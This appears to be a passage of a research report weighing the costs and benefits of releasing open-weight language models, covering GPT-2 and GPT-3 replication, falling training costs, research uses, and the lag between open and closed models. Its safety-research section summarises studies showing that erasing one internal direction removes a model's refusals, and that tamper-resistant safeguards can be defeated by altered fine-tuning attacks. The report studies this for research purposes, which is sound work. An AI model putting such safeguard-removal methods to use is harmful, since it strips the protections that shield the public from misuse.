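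In March 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that it said performed comparably to R1 with about a twentieth of the parameters. Alibaba had published a preview of QwQ in November 2024, so it was already working on reasoning models before R1 appeared. Withholding R1 would therefore probably have delayed the public release of an open model of this kind by months at most. This estimate is uncertain because Alibaba may have learned from DeepSeek's paper.

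### GPT-3 and the cost of a larger model

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how similar models spread and found a much longer delay.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper but did not publish the weights. The first successful replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months. Cottier counted a model as a replication only if its developer trained it from scratch with an identical design and its scores were within 2% of the original's. Researchers had to apply for access to the largest version of OPT, but by the summer of 2022 anyone could get BLOOM, which was similar to GPT-3. In November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3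 paper, Cottier was still 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3.

Cottier found that computing was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3, followed by expertise. He estimated that the final training run cost $12 million and that the project's total computing, including experiments and failures, cost $49 million. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that Leahy helped to found, tried and failed to replicate GPT-3 with donated computing. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had built a model of this class on its own in the two years after GPT-3's publication.

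| Original model | Later model | Time after the original's announcement | How close it came | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Grover | 3½ months | Better at fake news | Researchers by email; everyone from September 2019 |
| GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | 4 months | Much worse | Nobody else |
| GPT-2 | OpenGPT-2 | 6 months | Slightly worse | Everyone |
| LLaMA 7B | OpenLLaMA 7B | 3½ months | About equal | Everyone |
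| DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | 6 weeks | About equal, according to Alibaba | Everyone |
| GPT-3 | Gopher | 7 months | Better | Nobody outside the company |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B | 23 months | About equal | Approved researchers |

Judging by OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, withholding a model seems to buy more time when the model is expensive to replicate. Two students with a generous sponsor could afford to replicate GPT-2. Replicating GPT-3 took millions of dollars, and the companies with that much to spend mostly kept their own models private too.

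### How falling costs shorten a delay

Training a given model gets cheaper every year as chips and methods improve. In his newsletter, *Import AI 375*, Clark compared a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 with his own rough estimate of $250 in 2024. He also doubled both figures to be cautious, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

The cost fell 200-fold in five years. That is about 7.6 halvings, or one roughly every eight months. If the cost fell at a steady rate, it was $50,000 ÷ 200^(*t*/60) after *t* months.

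Two later calculations suggest that Clark's estimate was reasonable. Willison (2024) reported in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had written a program that could train the smallest GPT-2 for $20. The full model is about 12.6 times larger, so training it on the same amount of text would cost around $250. This is a low estimate because developers would normally use more text for a larger model.

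Willison (2026) quoted newer figures from Karpathy, who had spent about $73 training a model that beat the full GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. Karpathy put the cost of training the original GPT-2 at $43,000. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months.

| Model and rate | Cost at the start | After nine months | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Clark's rate | $50,000 | About $23,000 | About $2,100 |
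| GPT-2, Karpathy's rate | $43,000 | About $22,000 | About $2,800 |
| GPT-3, if its cost fell at Clark's rate | $12 million | About $5.4 million | About $500,000 |

The cost of training fell from $50,000 to $23,000 over nine months, but this made little difference to who could copy GPT-2. A company or a large fraud group could already afford the higher price, and most individuals still needed a sponsor at the lower one. The delay ended when it did because someone with free computing chose to publish.

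A three-year delay would have been much harder to maintain. Training the model would have cost about $2,000 by then, so thousands of hobbyists could have paid for it themselves, and OpenAI would have had to persuade all of them not to publish. Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. His arithmetic supports this over five years, but it doesn't show that a delay of months is useless.

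At the same rate, GPT-3 would still be too expensive for hobbyists after three years, and its cost would take about five years to fall to $50,000. Cottier's estimates suggest a similar pace for large models. He put the final training run for OPT-175B at $1.7 million, a seventh of what he estimated GPT-3's had cost two years earlier, although his range for GPT-3 was $5 million to $33 million.

All these figures cover only one successful run by someone who already knows what to do. The Brown students used ten times as much computing as their best model needed, and Cottier estimated that GPT-3's whole project cost four times as much as its final run. Published code narrows the gap between the two over time, so the full cost of copying a model may fall faster than the cost of a single run.

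### Whether the announcement caused the copying

The copies of GPT-2 could be evidence that withholding it was futile, as expected by people who think others will build any model anyway. But OpenAI may have prompted the copying by publishing its method and announcing a striking result.

Some evidence suggests that other developers were already close. In late January 2019, about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Google researchers wrote that a related design might be able to generate "realistic, long articles". A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that this had influenced the release plan, because others seemed about to discuss the same ability. GPT-2 was also mostly a larger version of previously described models.

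But the people who made the copies were reacting to GPT-2. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned the model into "a myth", which made copying it more exciting, and that the code OpenAI had published was about 80% of what he needed. He did most of his work in April and May, and the Grover team also started in April, two months after the announcement.

The copies were not independent of one another. Grover, OpenGPT-2, CTRL and Leahy's model were all built using Google's cloud computing service. Gokaslan said Google saw GPT-2 as good marketing for its chips, which were then the easiest way to train such a model. The Brown students adapted Grover's published code. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, calls this process a "diffusion cascade", in which published tools, data and smaller models help others build a model that its developer has withheld. Counting the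 four copies as separate discoveries would overstate how easily others would have produced GPT-2 without OpenAI.

Clark suspects that fewer people would have copied the model if OpenAI had published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He may be right, but publishing would also have given malicious users the original in February, so they would not have needed a copy. Even if withholding the model led to more copies, it still gained six months if the first good one appeared in August. In the longer term, though, it made later models easier to build, because the copiers also published code and data.

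OpenAI could also have kept GPT-2 secret. GPT-3 gives some idea of what that might have achieved, because Cottier thinks OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing the paper about it. No known rival matched GPT-3 in that time. Microsoft announced a language model in early 2020, but it had 17 billion parameters, a tenth as many as GPT-3.

DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper appeared. Geoffrey Irving, who worked there, told Cottier that DeepMind had started building larger language models before the paper, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up this work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a plausible range of one to 18 months. He could not tell whether the cause was inside knowledge, the paper or the publicity that followed. Rethink Priorities identifies publicity about GPT-3's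 abilities as the most important factor that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing and free software.

Keeping GPT-2 secret might have gained more time than withholding only its weights. But OpenAI wanted people to use the delay to prepare for machine-written text, and it could not warn them about the model without also telling its competitors what was possible.

A dated record of every group that trained, or tried to train, a model comparable to GPT-2 would help to settle whether withholding it bought time. The record would need to include when each group reserved its computers, what it took from OpenAI's paper and code, what performance it reached, and whether it published the weights. If most groups had begun before OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and reached its level without using OpenAI's work, withholding the model could have gained little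 time. If most began in the following weeks and gave GPT-2 as their reason, the announcement probably caused much of the copying.

The record should include projects that failed. A group that gave up because it could not work out OpenAI's training settings would be evidence that withholding them helped, but such groups rarely publish anything. The record should also note who paid for the computing, because several copies may have depended on one sponsor.

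OpenAI must have learned some of this in 2019 from its conversations with other groups. It wrote that those conversations were difficult because they involved candid discussion of proprietary systems. An independent body could make this easier by collecting sealed, dated descriptions of projects and opening them only after a comparable model had become public. Companies could then avoid revealing their plans to competitors, and researchers could see who had been close.

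## Whether research and innovation gained

Delaying a model's release keeps it from researchers and small companies as well as spammers. How much researchers and companies lose depends on whether they need the weights or only need to query the model through a hosted service, and on whether another open model would meet their needs.

### Looking inside GPT-2

Some research is impossible without the weights. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the smallest GPT-2 model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model usually picks Mary. They replaced the activity of individual parts of the network with activity recorded on other sentences and checked whether the answer changed. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that pass information between words.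 Some heads detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and others copy the remaining name into the answer.

The researchers could not have done this work through an ordinary service, which returns only text. But the version of GPT-2 they used was one OpenAI had published on the first day, so they could have done the same work if OpenAI had never released the full model.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) did use the full model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated a large amount of text with it, picked out 1,800 samples that looked copied from its training data, and confirmed that 604 were. Some of those contained people's names and contact details. The work needed only the model's output and the probabilities it gave to words, which a service could have supplied.

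A model available only as a service can still be a poor basis for research. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that researchers often need information currently available only for open-weight models to judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

### Alpaca

LLaMA could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford added this training in *Alpaca*. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and used text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, to generate 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples, which took three hours on eight data-centre chips and cost less than $100.

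The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times, but acknowledged that the test was limited. Alpaca also produced false statements, such as that Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania.

The team could have run the same experiment through a service that allowed fine-tuning, but other researchers could not then have examined the resulting model's internals. The experiment also required more than LLaMA's weights, because the team depended on a closed model for its training examples.

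The main discovery, that a small set of examples can turn a text generator into an assistant, did not depend on LLaMA either. Eleven days after Alpaca, the software company Databricks announced Dolly, made by fine-tuning the older open model GPT-J on Alpaca's examples. LLaMA was a better model to start from, but Databricks reported that Dolly still followed instructions surprisingly well.

The LLaMA leak contributed little to Alpaca, because Taori and colleagues kept to Meta's research licence. Hobbyists may have gained more from the leak. By 14 March somebody had LLaMA running on an old Pixel 5 phone at about a second per token, according to Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*.

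### Llama 3.1 and R1

Llama 3.1 gave psychologists a large model they could retrain. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version on more than 10 million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models. Other researchers have disputed whether this means Centaur works like a human mind.

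The team could have done the fine-tuning through a service, but it also compared the model's internal activity with brain scans, which required the weights. Alibaba published Qwen2.5 72B, a model of about the same size, two months after Llama 3.1. If Qwen2.5 would have worked equally well, Llama 3.1 brought the result forward by two months at most.

The best-known early projects based on R1 hardly needed its weights. TinyZero used only DeepSeek's published method, and Open-R1 could have bought the answers it needed through DeepSeek's service. DeepSeek's paper and its permissive terms helped these projects at least as much as the weights did.

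### Counting papers

These examples don't show how common such work is. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 500,000 papers that cited pretrained AI models, and separated those that used a model from those that only mentioned one. Of the models scientists adopted since 2019, 78% were open. When scientists adopted an open model, they retrained it 40% of the time, compared with 18% for closed models.

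The gap suggests that scientists value being able to alter a model, although those who plan to alter one will naturally choose an open one. In 60% of cases they used the open model as it was, and a hosted service might have been enough for some of that work.

Image-recognition models accounted for 62% of adoptions in this research and language models for 25%. Nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, so few adoptions could have involved direct use of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

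*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) covers only language models. Dunivin searched 21 million articles and found 157,446, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which researchers had used a language model for the research itself and not just to write the paper. He treated papers that used only one model family as the best guide to which tool researchers prefer, because papers that use several are often comparing them.

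| Model family | Share of single-family papers, January to June 2026 | Share of papers using several families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

So far, scientists have mainly used gpt-oss as one of several models to test. Only 105 papers in the first half of 2026 relied on it alone, though Dunivin expects more because papers appear long after the research is done. His figures do not distinguish the original LLaMA from Llama 3.1, or R1 from DeepSeek's other models.

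Llama's share of single-family papers fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026, while the share for open models as a whole kept rising. Researchers evidently found it easy to do without Llama once they had alternatives. This is good evidence that they benefited from having some capable open model and didn't need any particular family.

It is less clear that researchers chose open-weight models for their openness. Among papers that used a single model family in 2026, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no apparent link to China, after adjusting for date and field. Papers from Chinese institutions were slightly less likely than the others to use open models from outside China. He concluded that price, language and local habits probably matter more than a commitment to open science.

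### The $24.8 billion estimate

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate for cheaper products. Nagle and Yue used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models. For each closed model in use in the summer of 2025, they looked for an open one that was both cheaper and better on a standard test. Qwen 235B, for example, cost $0.18 per million tokens and scored 75% on a test of graduate-level science, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 and scored 67%.

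The middle estimate is that customers would have saved 70.6% of all spending by switching in every such case. In a market of about $35.1 billion in 2025, that comes to $24.8 billion.

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much customers actually saved. If only closed models had existed, users of open models would have paid an estimated $350 million to $1.23 billion more, or 1.0% to 3.5% of spending. The larger figure is about a twentieth of the hypothetical $24.8 billion saving.

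The $24.8 billion estimate depends on some strong assumptions. OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market, and its customers may not be typical. The calculation compares models only on price and test scores, but a company may have good reasons to pay more, such as reliability, legal protection or the cost of rebuilding its software around a new model. It also assumes prices stay fixed, although closed developers would probably cut theirs if most of their customers were leaving. Some customers could also have saved money by moving to a cheaper closed model.

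The estimate of realised savings could be too low because it leaves out models that people run on their own machines, fine-tuned models, and any pressure that open models put on the prices of closed ones. It is also out of date. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that open models' share of the tokens on OpenRouter had risen from about 20% to 69.1% by mid-2026. Nagle works at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, but he and Yue state these limits plainly.

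Little of the saving is due to any one release. Besides R1 and gpt-oss, the open models that beat more expensive closed ones included DeepSeek V3, Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. If OpenAI had not published gpt-oss, most customers who wanted a cheap and capable open model could have used one of the others.

### Firms and poorer countries

Cheaper models do not necessarily make firms more productive. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The survey did not separate open from closed models, but if most firms noticed no gain from any AI, open models cannot have given many of them a large one.

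Firms have begun to use open models for real work, at least where switching is easy. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reported that in June 2026 about one in eight enterprise customers of Vercel's AI Gateway, another service that connects customers to many models, ran an open-weight model in production. That figure measures adoption, not how much the firms gained from it.

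OpenAI had also said that gpt-oss would benefit emerging markets. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) supports part of the reasoning. It argues that developing countries need to adapt AI to their own languages, institutions and data, but don't need to build huge general models. Open weights make it easier to adapt a model in this way.

Open-weight models also let people work without an internet connection. The World Bank's *Small AI, big bets* describes a Nigerian start-up whose tool transcribes and organises doctors' notes on a small computer in the hospital ward. A closed model that runs only on its developer's servers could not work offline. The tool shows what a local model makes possible, but it does not show that gpt-oss made it possible.

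High chatbot use doesn't necessarily show that research gained from a model's open weights. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had 11% to 14% of the market in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, according to AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*. But in many places where DeepSeek was popular, it was also the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones. People using that chatbot rely on DeepSeek's service and don't need the weights. Closed services also reach developing countries. More than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, eTrade for all reported.

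The poorest countries have gained least. *Can AI Close the Global Health Gap* reports that they account for less than 1% of the world's use of generative AI. To benefit, countries need affordable internet access, local data, digital skills and enough computing power, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A free model may reduce the need for internet access, but people still need digital skills and computing power to use it.

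### Safety research

Researchers have learned much about safeguards from open weights, including how to remove them. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activity of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model, one pattern of activity largely controlled whether it refused. Erasing the pattern made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

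No hosted service would have allowed this experiment. It used 13 models from four developers, so no single release was essential. The experiment helped developers understand why safeguards are fragile, but it also gave attackers a way to remove them without fine-tuning.

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards that last. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 against simulated attackers, and reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that its protections survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested this defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that small changes to the attack could defeat it. Because the weights were public, Qi and Wei's team could expose the weakness before developers came to rely on the method.

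This work has advanced knowledge more than protection, because a better method doesn't protect weights that people have already downloaded. Much of it also addresses a problem that open release creates, since a closed developer can stop customers from retraining its model, so it would be odd to count all of it as a benefit of releasing weights.

Some of the gains have wider use. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without sending its questions to the company, and a small website can run its own filter, such as Llama Guard 3. These are benefits, though nobody has measured how much harm they have prevented.

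### Grading the promises

None of the promises about research, safety or access included a figure or a date, so each gets "no forecast" for size and date. The table grades the rest. As with the warnings, a promise counts as right about the event if there is at least one good example.

| Promise | Event | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2019: publishing GPT-2 will help research | Right | Partly; some of the work needed only the smallest version or a service |
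| Meta, February 2023: researchers without large budgets will study LLaMA | Right | Partly; GPT-J could support similar work |
| Meta, February 2023: their work will reduce bias, toxicity and false statements | Not shown; Alpaca still had all three | Not shown |
| DeepSeek, January 2025: others will build on R1 | Right | Partly; its paper and its answers were often enough |
| OpenAI, August 2025: gpt-oss will speed up safety research | Not shown | Not shown |
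| OpenAI, August 2025: gpt-oss will help smaller organisations and emerging markets | Not shown | Not shown |

The research benefits of a model release are easier to document than the harms from misuse. Researchers name the model they used, so a reader can trace Alpaca to LLaMA with certainty, while a phishing email can rarely be traced to the model that wrote it. A simple count of known cases would therefore favour those who predicted benefits over those who warned of misuse.

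### Measuring the gain

A developer could measure what its next release does for research by staggering access. Suppose 400 qualified groups apply for a new model. The developer picks 200 at random to receive the weights immediately and gives the other 200 a service with fine-tuning instead for six months. Independent reviewers then judge each group's results without knowing which kind of access it had. If the two halves did equally well, few groups needed the weights. Both halves could also use every older open model, so any difference between them would reflect what this release added.

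To measure savings, researchers would need to know what companies actually spent before and after moving to an open model, including on staff, hosting and correcting mistakes. They could compare this with spending at similar companies that stayed with a closed model. In poorer countries, a health ministry could randomly assign some clinics to an offline open model and others to a closed service, then record how many patients each clinic treated and how often its notes contained errors.

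## Whether open models caught up and became the standard

Scientists relied on open models more in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, but they relied on Llama less. The distinction between open models and Llama also matters for two forecasts about competition. In spring 2023 a Google engineer wrote that open models would overtake Google's and OpenAI's, and in July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg predicted that Llama would become the standard, as Linux had. Much of the same evidence applies to both forecasts, but they need separate grades because developers don't always choose the most capable model.

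### The "no moat" memo

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, published his argument internally in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Someone later shared it on a public Discord server. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* for the research firm SemiAnalysis, and added that they disagreed with it. "Moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that protects a business from its competitors.

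Sernau thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. He acknowledged that Google's models were still slightly better, but he believed open models were catching up very quickly. His evidence came mainly from the six weeks after the LLaMA leak. By his timeline, a programmer had LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, by 12 March, though too slowly to be useful. Six days later, Georgi Gerganov had it running at a practical speed on a MacBook. University teams and a small company then made chatbots for $100 to $300 each. Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

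Much of this work was cheap because of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a learned correction to them. A model stores its weights in large tables. A table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. With LoRA, a developer trains two thin tables, *B* (4,096 by 8) and *A* (8 by 4,096), which together hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as *W*. Multiplying them gives a correction with the same dimensions as *W*, and the altered model uses *W* + *BA*.

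Sernau put the saving at a factor of up to several thousand. He also expected many small corrections to add up to a much larger change than any one of them could make. One person could teach a model to follow instructions, and another could add conversation. Training a giant new model from scratch would throw this work away. He therefore thought people improving small models every day would eventually beat companies that kept replacing large ones.

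He had seen something similar happen with image generators. Developers built marketplaces, interfaces and products around Stable Diffusion, whose weights were public, but not around OpenAI's closed DALL-E.

Sernau therefore predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was comparable, and that open models would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI's unless the company changed its stance on openness. He called Meta the one clear winner, because most of the outside work used LLaMA's design and Meta could put the results straight into its own products.

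Sernau's evidence that open models had nearly caught up was thin. One comparison, for a chatbot called Vicuna, used GPT-4 as the judge, a method Sernau himself called suspect. In another, people compared ChatGPT with Koala, a chatbot made at Berkeley, and more than half of the time they either preferred Koala or had no preference. This could be true even if people preferred ChatGPT more than twice as often as Koala, for example if 45% preferred ChatGPT, 20% preferred Koala and 35% had no preference.

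### Copying ChatGPT's style

Koala's seven makers and an eighth researcher soon examined such results more closely. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and the two smallest LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers, a method they called imitation. Their broad set of examples contained about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a sharing website, about 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord. For the narrow set, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

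About 70 paid reviewers compared answers from the broadly trained imitation models with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The imitation models compared much less favorably on the Natural Questions benchmark, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
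|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Broad imitation made both models worse at answering factual questions and widened the larger model's gap to ChatGPT from 11 points to 16. Narrow imitation cut the gap to 4 points, but only on the kind of question the model was trained on. The broadly trained models also did not improve on a programming test or a test of general academic knowledge.

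The reviewers seem to have rewarded style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, while the model trained on the most examples did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitation model's answer to a technical question was as neatly organised as ChatGPT's but completely wrong. When Gudibande and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, its ratings followed the same pattern as the reviewers', which further weakens the Vicuna comparison.

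Starting from a larger model helped far more than adding examples. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that companies able to build stronger models with more data, more computing power or better methods were best placed to keep an advantage. Sernau had argued nearly the opposite, that giant models were slowing Google down.

The study tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, although LLaMA came in sizes up to 65 billion. The researchers used only the simplest form of imitation, training on finished answers, and acknowledged that better methods might work. They also couldn't rule out that ChatGPT had seen some of the test questions during training, which would have exaggerated its lead.

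The results are good evidence that nobody could make the LLaMA of early 2023 match ChatGPT for $100. They don't show that open models would stay behind, because a company could train a much stronger model and publish its weights, as Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others later did.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually express the gap as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open one matching it. The most systematic figures come from Epoch AI, which combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day in a period, Epoch takes the best open model available and counts the days since a clearly better closed model first appeared. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

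Open models lagged by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, up from about three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

The result depends on what "clearly better" means. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results and, generously, counts an open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was higher than GPT-5's 150.0 on its release in August 2025, but lower than the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that Google released that November. K2.6 could still count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, because the uncertainty in the scores is larger than the difference between them. If an open model needed the higher score to count as level, the average lag would be six months.

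The gap in points also suggests a lag of more than four months. It averaged 8 points in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Some delays were much longer than the average. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, before Sernau published his memo. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a test in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems, and finds that no open model matched GPT-4 until the 405-billion-parameter Llama, more than a year later. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came out four months after OpenAI's o1-preview but did not fully match it on this test.

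The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has separately tested how well AI models can hack. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need at least ten years' experience in computer security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

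AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. The main network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. From the two results, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. The upper figure is less certain than the lower one because AISI had only a few simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model it tested, did worse on the main network than a seven-month-old closed model that was not among the best at hacking when it was released.

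| Measure | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many tests combined | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, many tests combined | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI, hacking | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

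The last row, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, casts doubt on a steady narrowing of the lag in hacking. It doesn't necessarily mean that the lag grew again over the summer, because the two organisations used different tests. AISI had warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

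In other comparisons, too, how far open models lagged depends on the question. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis in June 2026, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model by then scored 60. That gap would matter to a customer who wants the best available model, but might not matter to one who wants GPT-5.4's abilities for less money. The gap in hacking was large. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on the government test of building attacks in which Kimi K3 scored 32%.

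The true lag may be longer than the general index shows, for two reasons. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. The index also leaves out models that companies use internally but have not released. An evaluator could address the first problem by keeping one private set of tests, running every major model on it and publishing the lag each month. Addressing the second would require information that only the closed developers could supply.

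Sernau was right about small models in one respect. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. A hobbyist could run a model as good as the best model of the previous year, but could not have trained it.

### Why customers kept paying

A company can lose most of its lead in capability and still have an advantage in revenue, distribution or computing power. Sernau did not separate these advantages. He reasoned that Google and OpenAI could no longer charge for their models if open models were about equal.

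Closed developers' revenue grew enormously after he wrote. By August 2026, Anthropic, which publishes no weights for its Claude models, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $65 billion a year, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Open models had been only months behind for most of that time, and some were cheaper to use. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

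A closed model that is a few months ahead of open ones can be worth its higher price when that price is small compared with the cost of the work. Suppose a company pays a programmer $10,000 a month and can choose between a closed model for $200 a month and a slightly older open one for $20. If the closed model saves 2% more of the programmer's time, that time is worth $200 a month, which justifies paying the extra $180. For sorting a million customer emails, where both models do the job well enough, the company should choose the cheaper one.

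This also helps explain how open models can have a large share of use but a small share of spending. By mid-2026 they handled 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter. If an open model's tokens cost a tenth as much as a closed model's, that share of tokens would account for about 18% of spending.

However, Sernau wrote that people would not pay when free alternatives were "comparable in quality", and for much of the period they were not. Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the firm that had published the memo three years earlier, claimed that nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, which is an exaggeration. But they believed GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic's money. If so, open models were only starting to become comparable in the summer of 2026, and the following year will be a fairer test of the forecast. If Sernau was right,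 closed developers should lose customers or cut their prices sharply for the tasks on which open models have caught up. If they keep growing without doing either, he was wrong about how customers would behave as well as about timing.

He wrote little about distribution, though Google had plenty of it. A company with a popular search engine, phone system or messaging app can put its model in front of people who would never compare test scores. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta planned to use its newest models in an assistant across Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and its smart glasses. An open model published on Hugging Face reaches developers, but other people get it only if someone else distributes it to them.

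The evidence on computing power is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, and gives a speculative figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 11 times as many. K2.5 still came within two points of GPT-5 on the index less than six months after GPT-5's release, so OpenAI's large advantage in computing power did not give it a long lead.

But training K2.5 took far more computing power than a hobbyist would have. A single data-centre chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would have needed about 460 years. In 2023 Sernau wrote that one person with a good laptop could do work that had once taken a whole research organisation. That was true of fine-tuning, but the models that later came close to GPT-5 came from well-funded companies that trained them from scratch, which he had called the hard path.

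### Llama after 3.1

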